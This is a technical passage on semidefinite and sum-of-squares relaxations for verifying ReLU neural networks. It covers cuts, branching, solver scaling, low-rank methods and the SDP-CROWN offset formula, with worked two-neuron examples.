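Sums of squares offer a systematic way to tighten the bound. The earlier proof that y ≤ 2.5 in the two-neuron network wrote 2.5 − y as squares plus constant multiples of the constraints. A more general proof of y ≤ γ allows polynomials as multipliers:

γ − y = σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + τ₁h₁ + τ₂h₂ + …

Here each gᵢ ≥ 0 is an inequality of the problem, each hⱼ = 0 is an equation, each σᵢ is a sum of squares, and each τⱼ is an arbitrary polynomial. The relaxation order ω limits every term to degree 2ω. At order 1 the multipliers of the constraints are constants, and if the box constraints are quadratic, the result is the relaxation discussed so far. At order 2 the multipliers can be quadratic. Finding the smallest γ at a given order is again a semidefinite program.

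Order 2 repairs the single neuron on [−5, 1]. With a = ReLU(z),

1 − a = (1 − a)² + a(1 − a)² + a²(1 − z) − a·a(a − z).

The first three terms are non-negative because a ≥ 0 and z ≤ 1, and the last is 0 by the ReLU equation. So a ≤ 1, which is the exact bound, whereas order 1 gives a bound of 1.125.

Azuma and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper that the bound never gets worse as ω grows, and that it converges to the true maximum under a technical condition, which ReLU problems over a box satisfy. The difficulty is that the matrix for σ₀ grows quickly. With n variables, it has one row for each product of at most ω variables, or (n + ω)!/(n!·ω!) rows in total. The two-neuron network has four variables, so it needs 5 rows at order 1, 15 at order 2 and 35 at order 3. Raghunathan and colleagues' MNIST network needs 1,135 rows at order 1 and 644,680 at order 2, where the matrix has more than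 200 billion distinct entries.

Convergence doesn't guarantee an exact bound at any finite order. In the two-neuron network over the box, no order contains a proof that y ≤ 2. Such a proof would be an identity, so both of its sides would have to change equally when any variable changes. Consider the corner (1, −1), where z₁ = a₁ = 0 and y = 2, and increase a₁ alone. The left side, 2 − a₁ − a₂, falls. To first order, the right side can't fall:

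- The sums of squares that vanish at this corner are at their minimum there.
- The constraints a₁ ≥ 0 and a₁ − z₁ ≥ 0 have non-negative multipliers, and their left sides rise.
- The product a₁(a₁ − z₁) doesn't change, because both of its factors are 0.

The hierarchy can still prove y ≤ 2 + ε for any ε > 0, but the order may have to increase as ε shrinks.

### Neurons that share inputs in pairs

In their 2026 paper, Azuma and colleagues look for networks with one hidden layer and a box of inputs for which order 2 is already exact. They first remove the stable neurons, whose activations are linear over the box. They then draw an input-sharing graph, with a point for each unstable neuron and an edge between any two that share an input. If the graph has no edges, the neurons separate completely, as they do with a diagonal weight matrix. The new result covers matchings, which are graphs where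 every neuron has at most one neighbour.

Each connected pair must also be what they call a regular rank-one edge, which has two requirements:

1. The two neurons' weights on the shared inputs must be proportional, so that these inputs affect both neurons through a single number s.
2. Whatever the shared inputs are, each neuron's private inputs must still be able to make its pre-activation either positive or negative.

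Within each pair, the objective must also depend on the inputs only through s and the two weighted sums of private inputs.

Once s is fixed, the two neurons no longer affect each other. Azuma and colleagues show that the smallest convex set containing all the pair's possible values is determined by the two extreme values of s, where it is a product of two triangles. Each linear inequality describing this set involves s and only one of the neurons. A proof for the pair is therefore a sum of single-neuron proofs. A proof for the whole network is a sum over its pairs and isolated neurons, which keeps every semidefinite block small.

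Their worked example has four inputs in [−1, 1] and the pre-activations

z₁ = x₁/2 + x₂, z₂ = −x₁/2 + x₃, z₃ = x₄ and z₄ = x₂ + 2.

The fourth neuron is always active, the first two share the input x₁, and the third shares no input. The maximum of the output a₁ + 2a₂ − a₃ + a₄ is 6.5. For the first two neurons, a solver found an order-2 proof of the exact value, with a numerical error of about 10⁻⁸ in the coefficients. The order-1 relaxation is close, but it allows an output of 6.508.

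The general theorem needs some caution because its proof relies on the claim that, for one neuron over any box, every valid linear inequality has an order-2 proof. The inequality a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ from the two-neuron network is valid, but by the argument at the corner (1, −1), it has no such proof at any order. The claim therefore needs an extra condition, at least where a pre-activation is exactly 0 at a corner of the box.

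A semidefinite program may not be necessary even where the theorem holds. Linear inequalities describe the pair's convex set completely, and Azuma and colleagues give a linear program that optimises over it. The joint relaxation of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, which treats one neuron together with its inputs, is also exact in this setting. The theorem mainly advances the theory of sparse sum-of-squares proofs. Azuma and colleagues leave open what happens when a neuron has two or more neighbours, or when a pair shares inputs through more than one number.

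### An exact convex formulation

*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* starts from an exact but NP-hard convex problem over completely positive matrices (sums of matrices wwᵀ where each w has no negative entries) and treats existing semidefinite verifiers as relaxations of it.

Complete positivity makes the problem exact when it is written in non-negative variables such as 1 + x, 1 − x, a and the slack s = a − z. The ReLU equation then becomes a·s = 0. A completely positive matrix is a sum of terms wwᵀ with every w non-negative, so its entry for a·s is a sum of products of non-negative numbers. If the sum is 0, every product is 0, so each w satisfies the ReLU equation separately. Each w also satisfies the linear equations, because the problem requires their squared errors to be 0 and a sum of squares is 0 only if every square is.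 Each w is therefore, up to scale, an actual computation of the network, and the matrix is an average over actual inputs, so the bound is exact.

A positive semidefinite matrix is also a sum of matrices wwᵀ, but w can have negative entries. Positive and negative products can then cancel, so the ReLU equation may hold for the sum without holding for any single w. The false solution of the two-neuron network can therefore give (a₁ − z₁)(1 + x₂) a negative value, which is impossible with a completely positive matrix.

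The exact formulation therefore separates two sources of error in a semidefinite verifier. The verifier may omit constraints needed to represent the network. If it keeps them all, any remaining error comes from replacing the completely positive matrices with a larger set.

### How far practical networks are from these conditions

The input-sharing condition rules out almost every standard layer. In a fully connected layer, every neuron normally receives all the inputs, so no neuron has private inputs and no pair can be regular. The theorem therefore covers such a layer only if it has at most one unstable neuron. Even the slow method of Zhao and colleagues left far more than one neuron unstable. Neurons in a convolutional layer share fewer inputs, but still too many to meet the condition. The first layer of the convolutional network that Zhang tested has 16 filters, so 16 neurons receive the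 same patch of pixels at each position, and neighbouring patches overlap.

Depth can also prevent the relaxation from being exact. Zhang solved 1,000 instances of the target problem for each of several depths and radii, using the activations of one MNIST image as the target and another image as the starting point. On the convolutional network, the relaxation had a rank-one solution in up to 100% of instances when he used only the first layer, but in none with two or more layers. The algorithm he used for this network searches only matrices of rank at most two, so it can miss a solution, although in his experience it succeeded whenever the relaxation was exact. Each instance took 15 to 60 minutes.

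He also approximated the ordinary misclassification problem on a network with a single layer of 50 neurons, by moving the target away as r grew. The relaxation was exact when r was between 0.07 and 0.4 or above 60, and loose between 0.4 and 60. Even when it was loose, the input read from its solution was always misclassified, so the relaxation was useful for finding attacks.

For trained networks with several layers, solving one semidefinite relaxation usually does not give the exact value. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) adds constraints in rounds to narrow the gap between the bound and the exact value. Lan, Brueckner and Lomuscio combine a tighter semidefinite relaxation with branch-and-bound, which can provably close the gap.

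## Tighter and cheaper semidefinite programs

The basic semidefinite relaxation can be looser than the triangle relaxation, and solving it can take hours per image. Researchers have tightened it with extra constraints, called cuts, and with branching. To reduce the computation, they have split the matrix M into smaller ones, removed neurons from it and written special-purpose solvers.

### Where the triangle is tighter

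For a single neuron a = ReLU(z) with z in [−1, 3], the semidefinite relaxation's upper bound on a is the curve (z + √(2z + 3))/2. At z = 1 this bound is (1 + √5)/2, about 1.618, whereas the triangle relaxation's upper bound is 1.5. A linear bound with the triangle's slope, 0.75, needs an offset of at least 0.875 to stay above the curve, which it then touches at z = 0.5. The triangle's own offset is 0.75.

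For an interval with centre c and half-width r, the same calculation gives an offset that is too large by c²/(4r). The two relaxations therefore agree only when c = 0. The excess reaches r/4 at c = r, where the neuron has just become stable and the triangle is exact. The formula also holds for a first-layer neuron with many inputs in a box, because the balls that confine the input vectors sum to a single ball containing the pre-activation vector.

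Raghunathan and colleagues state that the semidefinite relaxation is tighter than the linear one when there are several ReLUs. Their example has no biases and a box centred on 0. With one hidden layer, these conditions centre every pre-activation interval on 0, so the semidefinite bound is never looser. Without that symmetry, it can be looser even with several neurons. For two neurons with separate inputs in [−1, 3], the semidefinite relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.75 on a₁ + a₂ − 0.75(z₁ + z₂), while the triangle relaxation gives 1.5. Networks with biases and images with pixel values between 0 and 1 will rarely have the required symmetry.

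### Triangle cuts

The simplest remedy is to add the triangle's upper line to the semidefinite program as a linear constraint on M:

M[a] ≤ u(M[z] − l)/(u − l).

This requires one inequality per unstable neuron. The combined program is at least as tight as either relaxation alone, and it reduces the offset from 0.875 to 0.75 for the neuron above. In the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the bound stays at 2.414 because both pre-activation intervals are centred on 0.

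Every actual computation of the network satisfies the cut, so adding it cannot make a bound unsound. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* calls such constraints "strengthening" to distinguish them from those needed to define the network.

Batten and colleagues (2021) split a semidefinite program by layers and added triangle cuts. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2023), in *Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification*, describe the result as the tightest semidefinite relaxation up to then, but say it still left a considerable gap on large networks.

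### Products of linear constraints

The reformulation-linearisation technique (RLT) multiplies pairs of linear inequalities, using the fact that the product of two non-negative quantities is non-negative. It then expands the results and replaces each product of variables with an entry of M. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio added such cuts to the layered program in 2022.

In the two-neuron network, the false solution behind the bound of 2.414 gives (a₁ − z₁)(1 + x₂) the impossible value −0.293. Suppose we require this product to be non-negative, along with its mirror image (a₂ − z₂)(1 − x₂). The following identity then proves a tighter bound:

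2.1625 − a₁ − a₂ =
0.8(1 − x₁²) + 0.1125(1 − x₂²)
\+ 1.6a₁(z₁ − a₁) + 1.6a₂(z₂ − a₂)
\+ (a₁ − z₁)(1 + x₂) + (a₂ − z₂)(1 − x₂)
\+ 0.8(a₁ + a₂ − x₁ − 1.25)² + 0.8(a₁ − a₂ − 1.625x₂)².

No term on the right is negative for an actual computation of the network, so y ≤ 2.1625. The best multipliers give √10 − 1, about 2.162. The two cuts therefore remove about 60% of the gap to the true maximum of 2. The other pairwise products of the box, ReLU and triangle constraints don't lower this bound further.

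The number of products grows quadratically with the number of linear inequalities. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 unstable neurons has 500 inequalities, two per input and three per neuron, which give more than 125,000 products. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio therefore used a heuristic to select a fraction of them.

Ma and Sojoudi, in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, conclude that RLT cuts only add computation time, but their proof is much narrower. It considers products of the constraints a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, and the only new cut it examines is the square of each neuron's own a − z, which is non-negative for any positive semidefinite M. Products with the input limits, which the proof does not cover, tighten the bound in the example.

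*(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) uses a relaxation that imposes a family of product constraints at once. It expresses the network in non-negative variables, such as a and a − z, and requires every entry of M to be non-negative. On 100 ReLU networks, its solutions matched the exact optimum in 95% of cases.

### Non-convex cuts

If we read the entries of M as averages, M[tt] − M[t]² is the variance of a quantity t. A real computation gives t a single value, so the variance is zero. Positive semidefiniteness only requires the variance to be non-negative, and Ma and Sojoudi attribute the relaxation gap to the missing requirement that it also be at most zero. They choose a set of directions and impose this requirement on the variance in each.

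In the two-neuron network's false solution, x₂ has variance 1. Forcing that variance to zero would lower the bound from 2.414 to about 2.10. The bound would still not be exact because x₁ could then have positive variance. If both inputs had zero variance, the bound would be 2.

The constraint M[tt] ≤ M[t]² describes the region below a parabola, which is not convex, so a semidefinite program cannot include it directly. If t lies in [l, u], one can use the straight line through the parabola's end points, called a secant:

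M[tt] ≤ (l + u)M[t] − lu.

For x₂ in [−1, 1] the secant gives M[x₂x₂] ≤ 1, which the program already contains. A shorter interval gives a new constraint. Splitting the interval at 0 gives M[x₂x₂] ≤ M[x₂] on the right half, which lowers the bound there to about 2.19. By symmetry, the left half has the same bound, so this bound holds for the whole box.

Ma and Sojoudi add such constraints in rounds, and no round worsens the bound. But Lan and colleagues point out that the method needs many linear cuts on top of the unsplit semidefinite program, so it doesn't scale well.

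Lan and colleagues' own method uses one direction per layer. In the last layer this direction corresponds to the output, and in earlier layers it combines neurons that are always active. Given a proven lower bound δ on the output, the method minimises the average of (output − δ)² over the relaxation, plus similar terms that penalise variance in earlier layers. Those extra terms are zero for any actual computation by the network. So if the minimum is d², every actual output is at least δ and at least d away from it, which makes δ + d a new lower bound.

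Each round solves another semidefinite program of about the same size as the layered one. Across nine networks, the method averaged 0.1 to 2.8 rounds per image and took 1.2 to 2.7 times as long in total as the layered program alone. The method would not improve the two-neuron bound, because the output already has zero variance in the false solution and all the variance is in other directions, such as x₂.

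### Branching

Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, derive the directions from the ReLU equation. The idea is easiest to see from

a(a − z) = (a − z/2)² − (z/2)².

Variance in the second square can cancel variance in the first, so the equation can hold on average even when the averages of a and z violate it. If the second square has no variance, the averages must satisfy the equation. Lan and colleagues use eigenvectors to find the corresponding harmful direction for each neuron, a combination of its inputs and its activation, and prove that each neuron has at most one. If no neuron has variance in its harmful direction, the first row of M contains the values of an actual computation and the bound is exact.

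The method adds a secant for each of these directions, solves the program and finds the neuron with the largest violation. It then halves that neuron's interval, solves the program on each half and continues with the subproblem that has the weakest bound. A secant exceeds the parabola by at most (u − l)²/4, so halving the interval cuts the secant's maximum error to a quarter.

The paper's abstract states that this procedure can provably close the gap, and the text says it can converge "in principle", but the theorem shows only that the bound is sound and at least as tight as before branching. A standard argument supports convergence in the limit. Along any endless chain of splits, the width of some interval shrinks to zero, and so does its violation. Because the algorithm always splits the interval with the largest violation, all the other violations must shrink to zero too.

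If the true minimum is positive, the branching method's bound becomes positive after finitely many splits. This guarantee is weaker than that of splitting ReLUs by sign, which ends after at most 2ⁿ cases. If the network is not robust, the published algorithm stops only at an iteration limit, unless one also searches for a counterexample. In the experiments, the method took 2 to 45% longer than the layered program without branching, which suggests that it rarely made many splits.

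### Why interior-point solvers are slow

Most of these methods use an interior-point solver, which keeps M strictly inside the set of positive semidefinite matrices and approaches the optimum in steps. For a matrix with n rows and a program with m constraints, Lan and colleagues give the cost of one step as

O(n³m + n²m² + m³) time and O(n² + m²) memory.

The factor n³ comes from operations on n×n matrices, and m³ from solving a system of m equations to find the next step.

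With m fixed, the time grows cubically, so doubling n multiplies it by eight. Zhang and colleagues give this rate per step and also observed roughly cubic growth in total solving time. But the basic relaxation has several constraints per neuron, and if m grows in proportion to n, the time grows as n⁴. If m grows like n², as it does with all the RLT products, the time grows as n⁶ and the memory as n⁴. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) gives these last two figures.

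### Splitting the matrix by layers

A ReLU equation involves only products within one layer or between adjacent layers, so the program doesn't need one matrix for the whole network. Batten and colleagues use a smaller matrix for each pair of adjacent layers and require neighbouring matrices to agree on the layer they share.

Without other changes, using the small matrices gives the same bound as using the full matrix M. Each small matrix holds the dot products of a set of vectors. Two neighbouring sets have the same dot products on their shared layer, so we can rotate one set until its shared vectors coincide with the other's. Repeating this places all the vectors in one space, and their dot products supply the missing entries of M.

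For an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, the full matrix has 1,585 rows, while the split version has one matrix with 885 rows and seven with 201. Splitting cuts the sum of the cubed matrix sizes to about a fifth. Lan and colleagues measured a drop from 2,148 to 446 seconds per image on a network of this shape, although their layered program also removes inactive neurons. The gain is smaller when the input layer accounts for most of the full matrix. On a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs and only 40 hidden neurons, the time fell from 7,804 to 3,663 seconds.

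The agreement between neighbouring matrices also has a cost. It takes about 5,000 equations for a shared layer of 100 neurons.

### Solving the dual with network passes

Dathathri and colleagues avoid storing M at all. Verification needs only a bound, so they work with the multipliers of the dual problem. Adding the weighted constraints to the objective gives a quadratic function of all the activations x:

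c(λ) + g(λ)·x + ½x·H(λ)x.

The multipliers λ determine the number c, the vector g and the matrix H, which are the coefficients of a quadratic function of the activations. An upper bound on this function over the activation limits is also an upper bound on the network's output.

They express that bound in terms of the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that depends linearly on the multipliers. The only remaining constraints are that the multipliers be non-negative. Each iteration finds an eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue, uses it to calculate how the bound changes with each multiplier, and adjusts the multipliers to lower the bound. It then sets any negative multipliers to zero.

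Finding the eigenvector only requires multiplying the matrix by vectors. Forward and backward passes through the network compute these products, so the matrix never has to be stored. Memory use therefore grows linearly with the number of neurons, and each iteration needs a fixed number of passes. Because the passes run well on graphics processors, Dathathri and colleagues could verify convolutional networks too large for interior-point solvers. They also verified a quadratic property, the stability of an image decoder's output.

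Each such iteration takes little computation, but the method may need many. In the branching paper, Lan and colleagues estimated its running time from three images per network. Their estimates for three small MNIST networks ranged from 17,000 to 23,000 seconds per image, longer than the layered program took on each. On several deeper networks, the method certified no images.

### From approximate multipliers to a sound bound

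A numerical solver returns multipliers that may slightly violate the dual's matrix condition, and the bound it reports then has no proof. In the two-neuron network, let 0.85 and 0.34 be the multipliers for x₁² ≤ 1 and x₂² ≤ 1, and 0.7 that for each ReLU equation. These are close to the optimal values. With D = a₁ − a₂, they prove

y ≤ 2.404 + (−0.34x₂² + 0.7x₂D − 0.35D²).

The expression in brackets should never be positive, but at x₂ = D = 1 it is 0.01. Therefore, 2.404 is not a proven bound, and is below the relaxation's optimum of 2.414.

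One repair uses the largest eigenvalue of the bracket's matrix, which is about 0.00504, so the bracket is at most 0.00504(x₂² + D²). Interval arithmetic gives x₂² ≤ 1 and D² ≤ 4, so the error is at most about 0.025, and y ≤ 2.43 is sound.

Another repair is to raise the second multiplier from 0.34 to 0.35. The bracket becomes −0.35(x₂ − D)², which is never positive, and the bound is 2.4143.

Both repairs extend to large networks. If the violating matrix has largest eigenvalue ε and the squared length of the vector of activations is at most R, adding εR to the bound makes it valid. If every activation is rescaled to [−1, 1], R can be set to the number of rows in the matrix. With 1,135 rows, an eigenvalue of 0.0001 can add 0.11 to the bound, which may be enough to prevent certification. Raising the multipliers on the squares of individual activations can loosen the bound less, because the verifier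 can choose a different increase for each neuron.

Dathathri and colleagues include the eigenvalue correction in the objective, so every iteration gives a valid bound. But iterative methods usually approach the largest eigenvalue from below, so a rigorous proof still requires an upper bound on the final eigenvalue and an allowance for rounding errors.

### Low-rank factors

The Burer–Monteiro method writes M as YYᵀ, where Y has n rows and only a few columns. M is then always positive semidefinite. With two columns, the MNIST network needs only 2,270 numbers instead of almost 645,000 distinct entries. In the vector picture, using two columns restricts all the vectors to a plane, which is enough to represent the optimal matrix of the two-neuron network.

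Chiu and Zhang applied this method to verification in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022). They report that the basic version greatly reduced the relaxation gap and that adding limits from bound propagation almost closed it.

The problem in Y is not convex, so a solver can stop at a local optimum, whose value may not be a valid bound. The solver must therefore derive multipliers from its solution and check the dual's matrix condition. If the condition holds, the solution is globally optimal and its value is a valid bound. If it fails, the usual next step is to add a column to Y and continue the search.

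This check is harder when every entry of M must be non-negative. Zhang and colleagues explain that many sets of multipliers can then fit the same solution, and the set the solver returns may fail the check even if the solution is optimal. They search among the valid sets for one whose matrix has no negative eigenvalue. In their timing tests, the low-rank solver's running time grew about linearly with network size, while an interior-point solver's grew cubically.

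### One program for all classes

A verifier normally solves one semidefinite program for each wrong class, which means 99 programs per image on CIFAR-100. Boyer and colleagues combine them. They give each wrong class j a variable βⱼ that is 0 or 1, require exactly one of these to be 1, and minimise

(true class's score) − Σ βⱼ·(score of class j).

The exact minimum is the worst case over all wrong classes. The relaxation replaces the condition that βⱼ be 0 or 1 with the equation βⱼ² = βⱼ on the entries of the last layer's matrix, so it can mix several classes. Without further cuts, the bound can be looser than the one from separate programs, but never tighter. Boyer and colleagues add cuts to compensate, including one that requires the selected class to score at least as high as the other wrong classes. They also have time for more RLT cuts because they solve only one program. That program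 used 60 to 100% of the RLT cuts, while the separate programs in their comparison used 10%.

Boyer and colleagues also remove stable neurons. They drop inactive neurons and replace each active neuron in later layers with its pre-activation, a linear expression. This substitution creates products between non-adjacent layers, which the split matrices do not contain. They enclose these products between linear bounds, and the resulting program is smaller but somewhat looser. On a network with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, removing active neurons more than halved the time taken by the separate programs with RLT cuts.

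Their average times per image over all classes, in seconds, were as follows.

| Network | One program for all classes | Layered, with RLT cuts | Layered, without RLT cuts | Unsplit matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9×100 | 5,896 | 3,699 | 559 | 6,717 |
| MNIST, 9×200 | 5,054 | 12,184 | 906 | 48,817 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,091 | 92,776 | 72,136 | solver failed |

With ten classes, the layered program without RLT cuts is by far the fastest. On the 9×100 network, the combined program is slower than both layered programs and certifies fewer images. With 100 classes, the combined program is at least 34 times faster than either, although the layered programs' times come from a single image.

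The layered program is solved once per class, so its running time should grow roughly linearly with the number of classes, though Boyer and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. In another test with 5 to 67 classes, the combined program's time stayed roughly constant, while the time for the separate programs with RLT cuts rose steeply.

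## Slopes and offsets derived from the semidefinite dual

SDP-CROWN (2025) runs no semidefinite solver, whereas the verifiers in the previous section run one for every image. Chiu and colleagues worked by hand through the dual of a small semidefinite program for a single layer to derive a formula for the offset of a linear bound. Bound propagation can use this offset in place of its usual one. Unlike intervals, the formula accounts for a layer's pre-activations lying in a ball. It adds one parameter per layer.

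### What a box costs on a ball

When the input set is a ball, α-CROWN (bound propagation with tunable slopes) still builds its lines over intervals. It encloses the ball in a box, finds a linear bound that holds on the box, and then minimises it over the ball. The minimisation is exact, but the linear bound loses tightness because it must also hold at the corners of the box, which are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

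Chiu and colleagues explain the loss by comparing the linear bounds that are valid on each set. Every linear bound that holds on the box also holds on the ball, but many hold only on the ball. A verifier that could search all the bounds valid on the ball would find the true minimum, since the constant function equal to that minimum is one of them. But finding that constant is the original problem, so a practical method has to search a smaller family. α-CROWN searches a family of bounds that are valid on the whole box, while the bounds in SDP-CROWN's family only have to be valid on the ball.

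### The largest valid offset

Take one layer of n neurons whose pre-activations z lie in a ball with centre ẑ and radius ρ. Backward substitution has produced a weighted sum of the activations, c·ReLU(z), and needs a linear function below it. For a given slope vector g, the task is to find the largest h such that

c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z + h for every z in the ball.

The largest valid offset h is the minimum of c·ReLU(z) − g·z over the ball. The ReLUs make this problem non-convex, so Chiu and colleagues compute a lower bound on the minimum, which is also a valid offset.

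They first split each pre-activation into a positive and a negative part, z = u − v, where u = ReLU(z) and v = ReLU(−z). Their source for this step is the relaxation in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*. For each neuron, uᵢ and vᵢ are non-negative and at least one of them is 0, so uᵢvᵢ = 0 and zᵢ² = uᵢ² + vᵢ². The problem becomes: minimise

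(c − g)·u + g·v

subject to u ≥ 0, v ≥ 0, uᵢvᵢ = 0 for every neuron, and

‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2(u − v)·ẑ ≤ ρ² − ‖ẑ‖².

The objective is now linear. The last constraint describes the ball and is the only one that links different neurons. It does so through a sum of squares, with no products of one neuron's value and another's. The relaxation therefore doesn't need the large matrix M, with an entry for every pair of neurons. It needs only a 3×3 matrix for each neuron, with rows

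(1, uᵢ, vᵢ), (uᵢ, Uᵢ, 0) and (vᵢ, 0, Vᵢ),

where Uᵢ and Vᵢ stand for the squares of uᵢ and vᵢ, and the zeros express uᵢvᵢ = 0. The relaxation requires this matrix to be positive semidefinite.

The zeros allow a further simplification. When Uᵢ and Vᵢ are positive, the matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when uᵢ²/Uᵢ + vᵢ²/Vᵢ ≤ 1. One can therefore divide the 1 in the corner into two non-negative shares, pᵢ + qᵢ = 1, such that

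pᵢUᵢ ≥ uᵢ² and qᵢVᵢ ≥ vᵢ².

Each of these is the condition for a 2×2 matrix to be positive semidefinite. If we read the entries as averages over several inputs, pᵢ is the share of inputs for which the neuron is active and qᵢ is the share for which it is inactive.

### From the dual to a formula

The dual has a multiplier λ for the ball, a multiplier μᵢ for each equation pᵢ + qᵢ = 1, and multipliers sᵢ and tᵢ for uᵢ ≥ 0 and vᵢ ≥ 0. All of them are non-negative. The dual problem is to maximise

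−½(λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + μ₁ + … + μₙ)

subject to two constraints for each neuron:

- λμᵢ ≥ (cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ − sᵢ)²
- λμᵢ ≥ (gᵢ + λẑᵢ − tᵢ)².

This is a second-order cone program. *Conic quadratic optimization*, a chapter in the modelling guide from the solver company MOSEK, describes such a program as a linear program in which some groups of variables must also lie in quadratic cones. Here, each cone is the set where the product of two non-negative variables is at least the square of a third.

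No solver is necessary, because most of the variables have an obvious best value once λ is fixed. Each μᵢ lowers the objective, so it should be as small as the two constraints allow. The multipliers sᵢ and tᵢ can only reduce the expressions inside the squares, so the best choice is to cancel whichever expressions are positive. What remains for neuron i is

mᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ, gᵢ + λẑᵢ, 0),

and the smallest possible μᵢ is mᵢ²/λ. Substituting it into the objective gives the main theorem of Chiu and colleagues. For every slope vector g and every λ > 0, the bound c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z + h(g, λ) holds on the whole ball, where

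h(g, λ) = −½(λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + ‖m‖²/λ).

The case λ = 0 is also allowed if one takes the limit of the formula.

The usual semidefinite relaxation of this layer would have about n² variables, or a million for 1,000 neurons, while the formula has only one, λ. Any positive λ gives a sound bound, so a verifier can tune it by gradient ascent, as with α.

We can also check the formula without any semidefinite programming. It is equal to

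the minimum over all vectors z, inside or outside the ball, of c·ReLU(z) − g·z + ½λ(‖z − ẑ‖² − ρ²).

This minimum separates into one problem per neuron. The lowest value is −min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ, 0)²/(2λ) for positive zᵢ and −min(gᵢ + λẑᵢ, 0)²/(2λ) for negative zᵢ, and the smaller of the two is −mᵢ²/(2λ). Inside the ball, the term with λ is never positive, so c·ReLU(z) − g·z is at least h(g, λ) there. The term penalizes points outside the ball, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

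### Choosing the slopes and λ together

For a fixed z, the expression in that minimum is linear in g and λ. A pointwise minimum of linear functions is concave, so h is jointly concave in g and λ. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* lists the corresponding rule for convex functions, that their pointwise maximum is convex, among the operations that preserve convexity.

Suppose that the layer receives inputs x from a ball with centre x̂ and radius r, and that z = Wx + b. The lower bound on c·ReLU(z) is then

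g·(Wx̂ + b) − r‖Wᵀg‖ + h(g, λ).

The first term is linear in g and the other two are concave, so finding the best g and λ for one layer is a convex program. Gradient ascent with a suitable step size cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum.

This extends to several layers if the ball for each layer is fixed and all slopes are free. The expression in the minimum is also linear in c, and each layer's c is a linear function of the next layer's slopes, so the total bound is still concave. SDP-CROWN as published lacks this property because it takes its slopes from α-CROWN, which computes a layer's slopes by multiplying α by coefficients that depend on the α of later layers. Such products are not concave in general. Chiu and colleagues mention optimising g directly, but their main method uses α-CROWN's slopes.

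### The two-neuron network on the unit ball

We return to y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), now with inputs in the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. The true maximum of y is 2, at (1, 0). The weight matrix rotates and reflects the input and stretches every vector by √2, so the pre-activations fill exactly the disc of radius √2 around 0.

Each pre-activation ranges over [−√2, √2]. The best upper line over this interval has slope ½ and offset √2/2. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

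y ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + √2 = x₁ + √2,

which is at most 2.414. (The semidefinite relaxation gave the same number for the box, but this is a linear bound for the disc.)

For SDP-CROWN, an upper bound on y is a lower bound on −y, so c = (−1, −1) and the same two slopes give g = (−½, −½). The centre ẑ is 0, so both entries of m are −½ whatever λ is. With ρ² = 2 and ‖m‖² = ½,

h = −½(2λ + 1/(2λ)).

The best choice is λ = ½, which gives h = −1. In terms of y,

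y ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 1,

which is at most 2, the exact maximum. With λ = 1 or λ = ¼, the offset on y would be 1.25 and the bound 2.25, which is looser but still sound.

The new offset is easy to confirm by hand. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the sum y equals (z₁ + z₂)/2 + (|z₁| + |z₂|)/2. In a disc of radius √2, |z₁| + |z₂| is at most 2. The interval-based offset also covers the case where both absolute values are √2, which happens only at the corners of the enclosing square, at distance 2 from the centre.

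The inequality y ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1 appeared earlier as a multi-neuron bound, but here a formula gives it for the whole layer without a search. The triangle LP does not imply this inequality. At x = (1, 0), the LP's constraints allow both activations to be 1.207, so its bound on the disc stays at 2.414. SDP-CROWN can pass the convex relaxation barrier because it bounds the activations over a ball instead of a box.

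If both neurons in this example have slope t, the bound on y is 2 for every t from 0 to ½ and 4t for larger t up to 1, so the smaller slopes work as well as ½. The bound is a convex function of t, as the concavity result requires for an upper bound.

SDP-CROWN can also handle the original box, −1 ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ 1, by enclosing it in a disc. The corners of the box are √2 from its centre, so the pre-activations lie in a disc of radius 2, and the offset grows to √2. Over the box, the bound x₁ + √2 is at most 2.414, which matches the full semidefinite bound on this network.

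### Exactness on centred balls

If the ball is centred at 0, then λ drops out of m, which becomes mᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ, gᵢ, 0). The best multiplier is λ = ‖m‖/ρ, and the offset is

h = −ρ‖m‖.

Chiu and colleagues prove that this is the largest valid offset for any slope vector g, so the semidefinite relaxation loses nothing in this case. The proof finds the true minimum of (c − g)·u + g·v. A positive pre-activation of size yᵢ changes the objective by (cᵢ − gᵢ)yᵢ, and a negative one of the same size changes it by gᵢyᵢ. Let mᵢ be the lower of these two coefficients, or 0 if neither is negative. The minimum is then the smallest value of m·y over vectors y of length at most ρ. The best y points in the direction opposite to m and gives −ρ‖m‖, which matches the formula.

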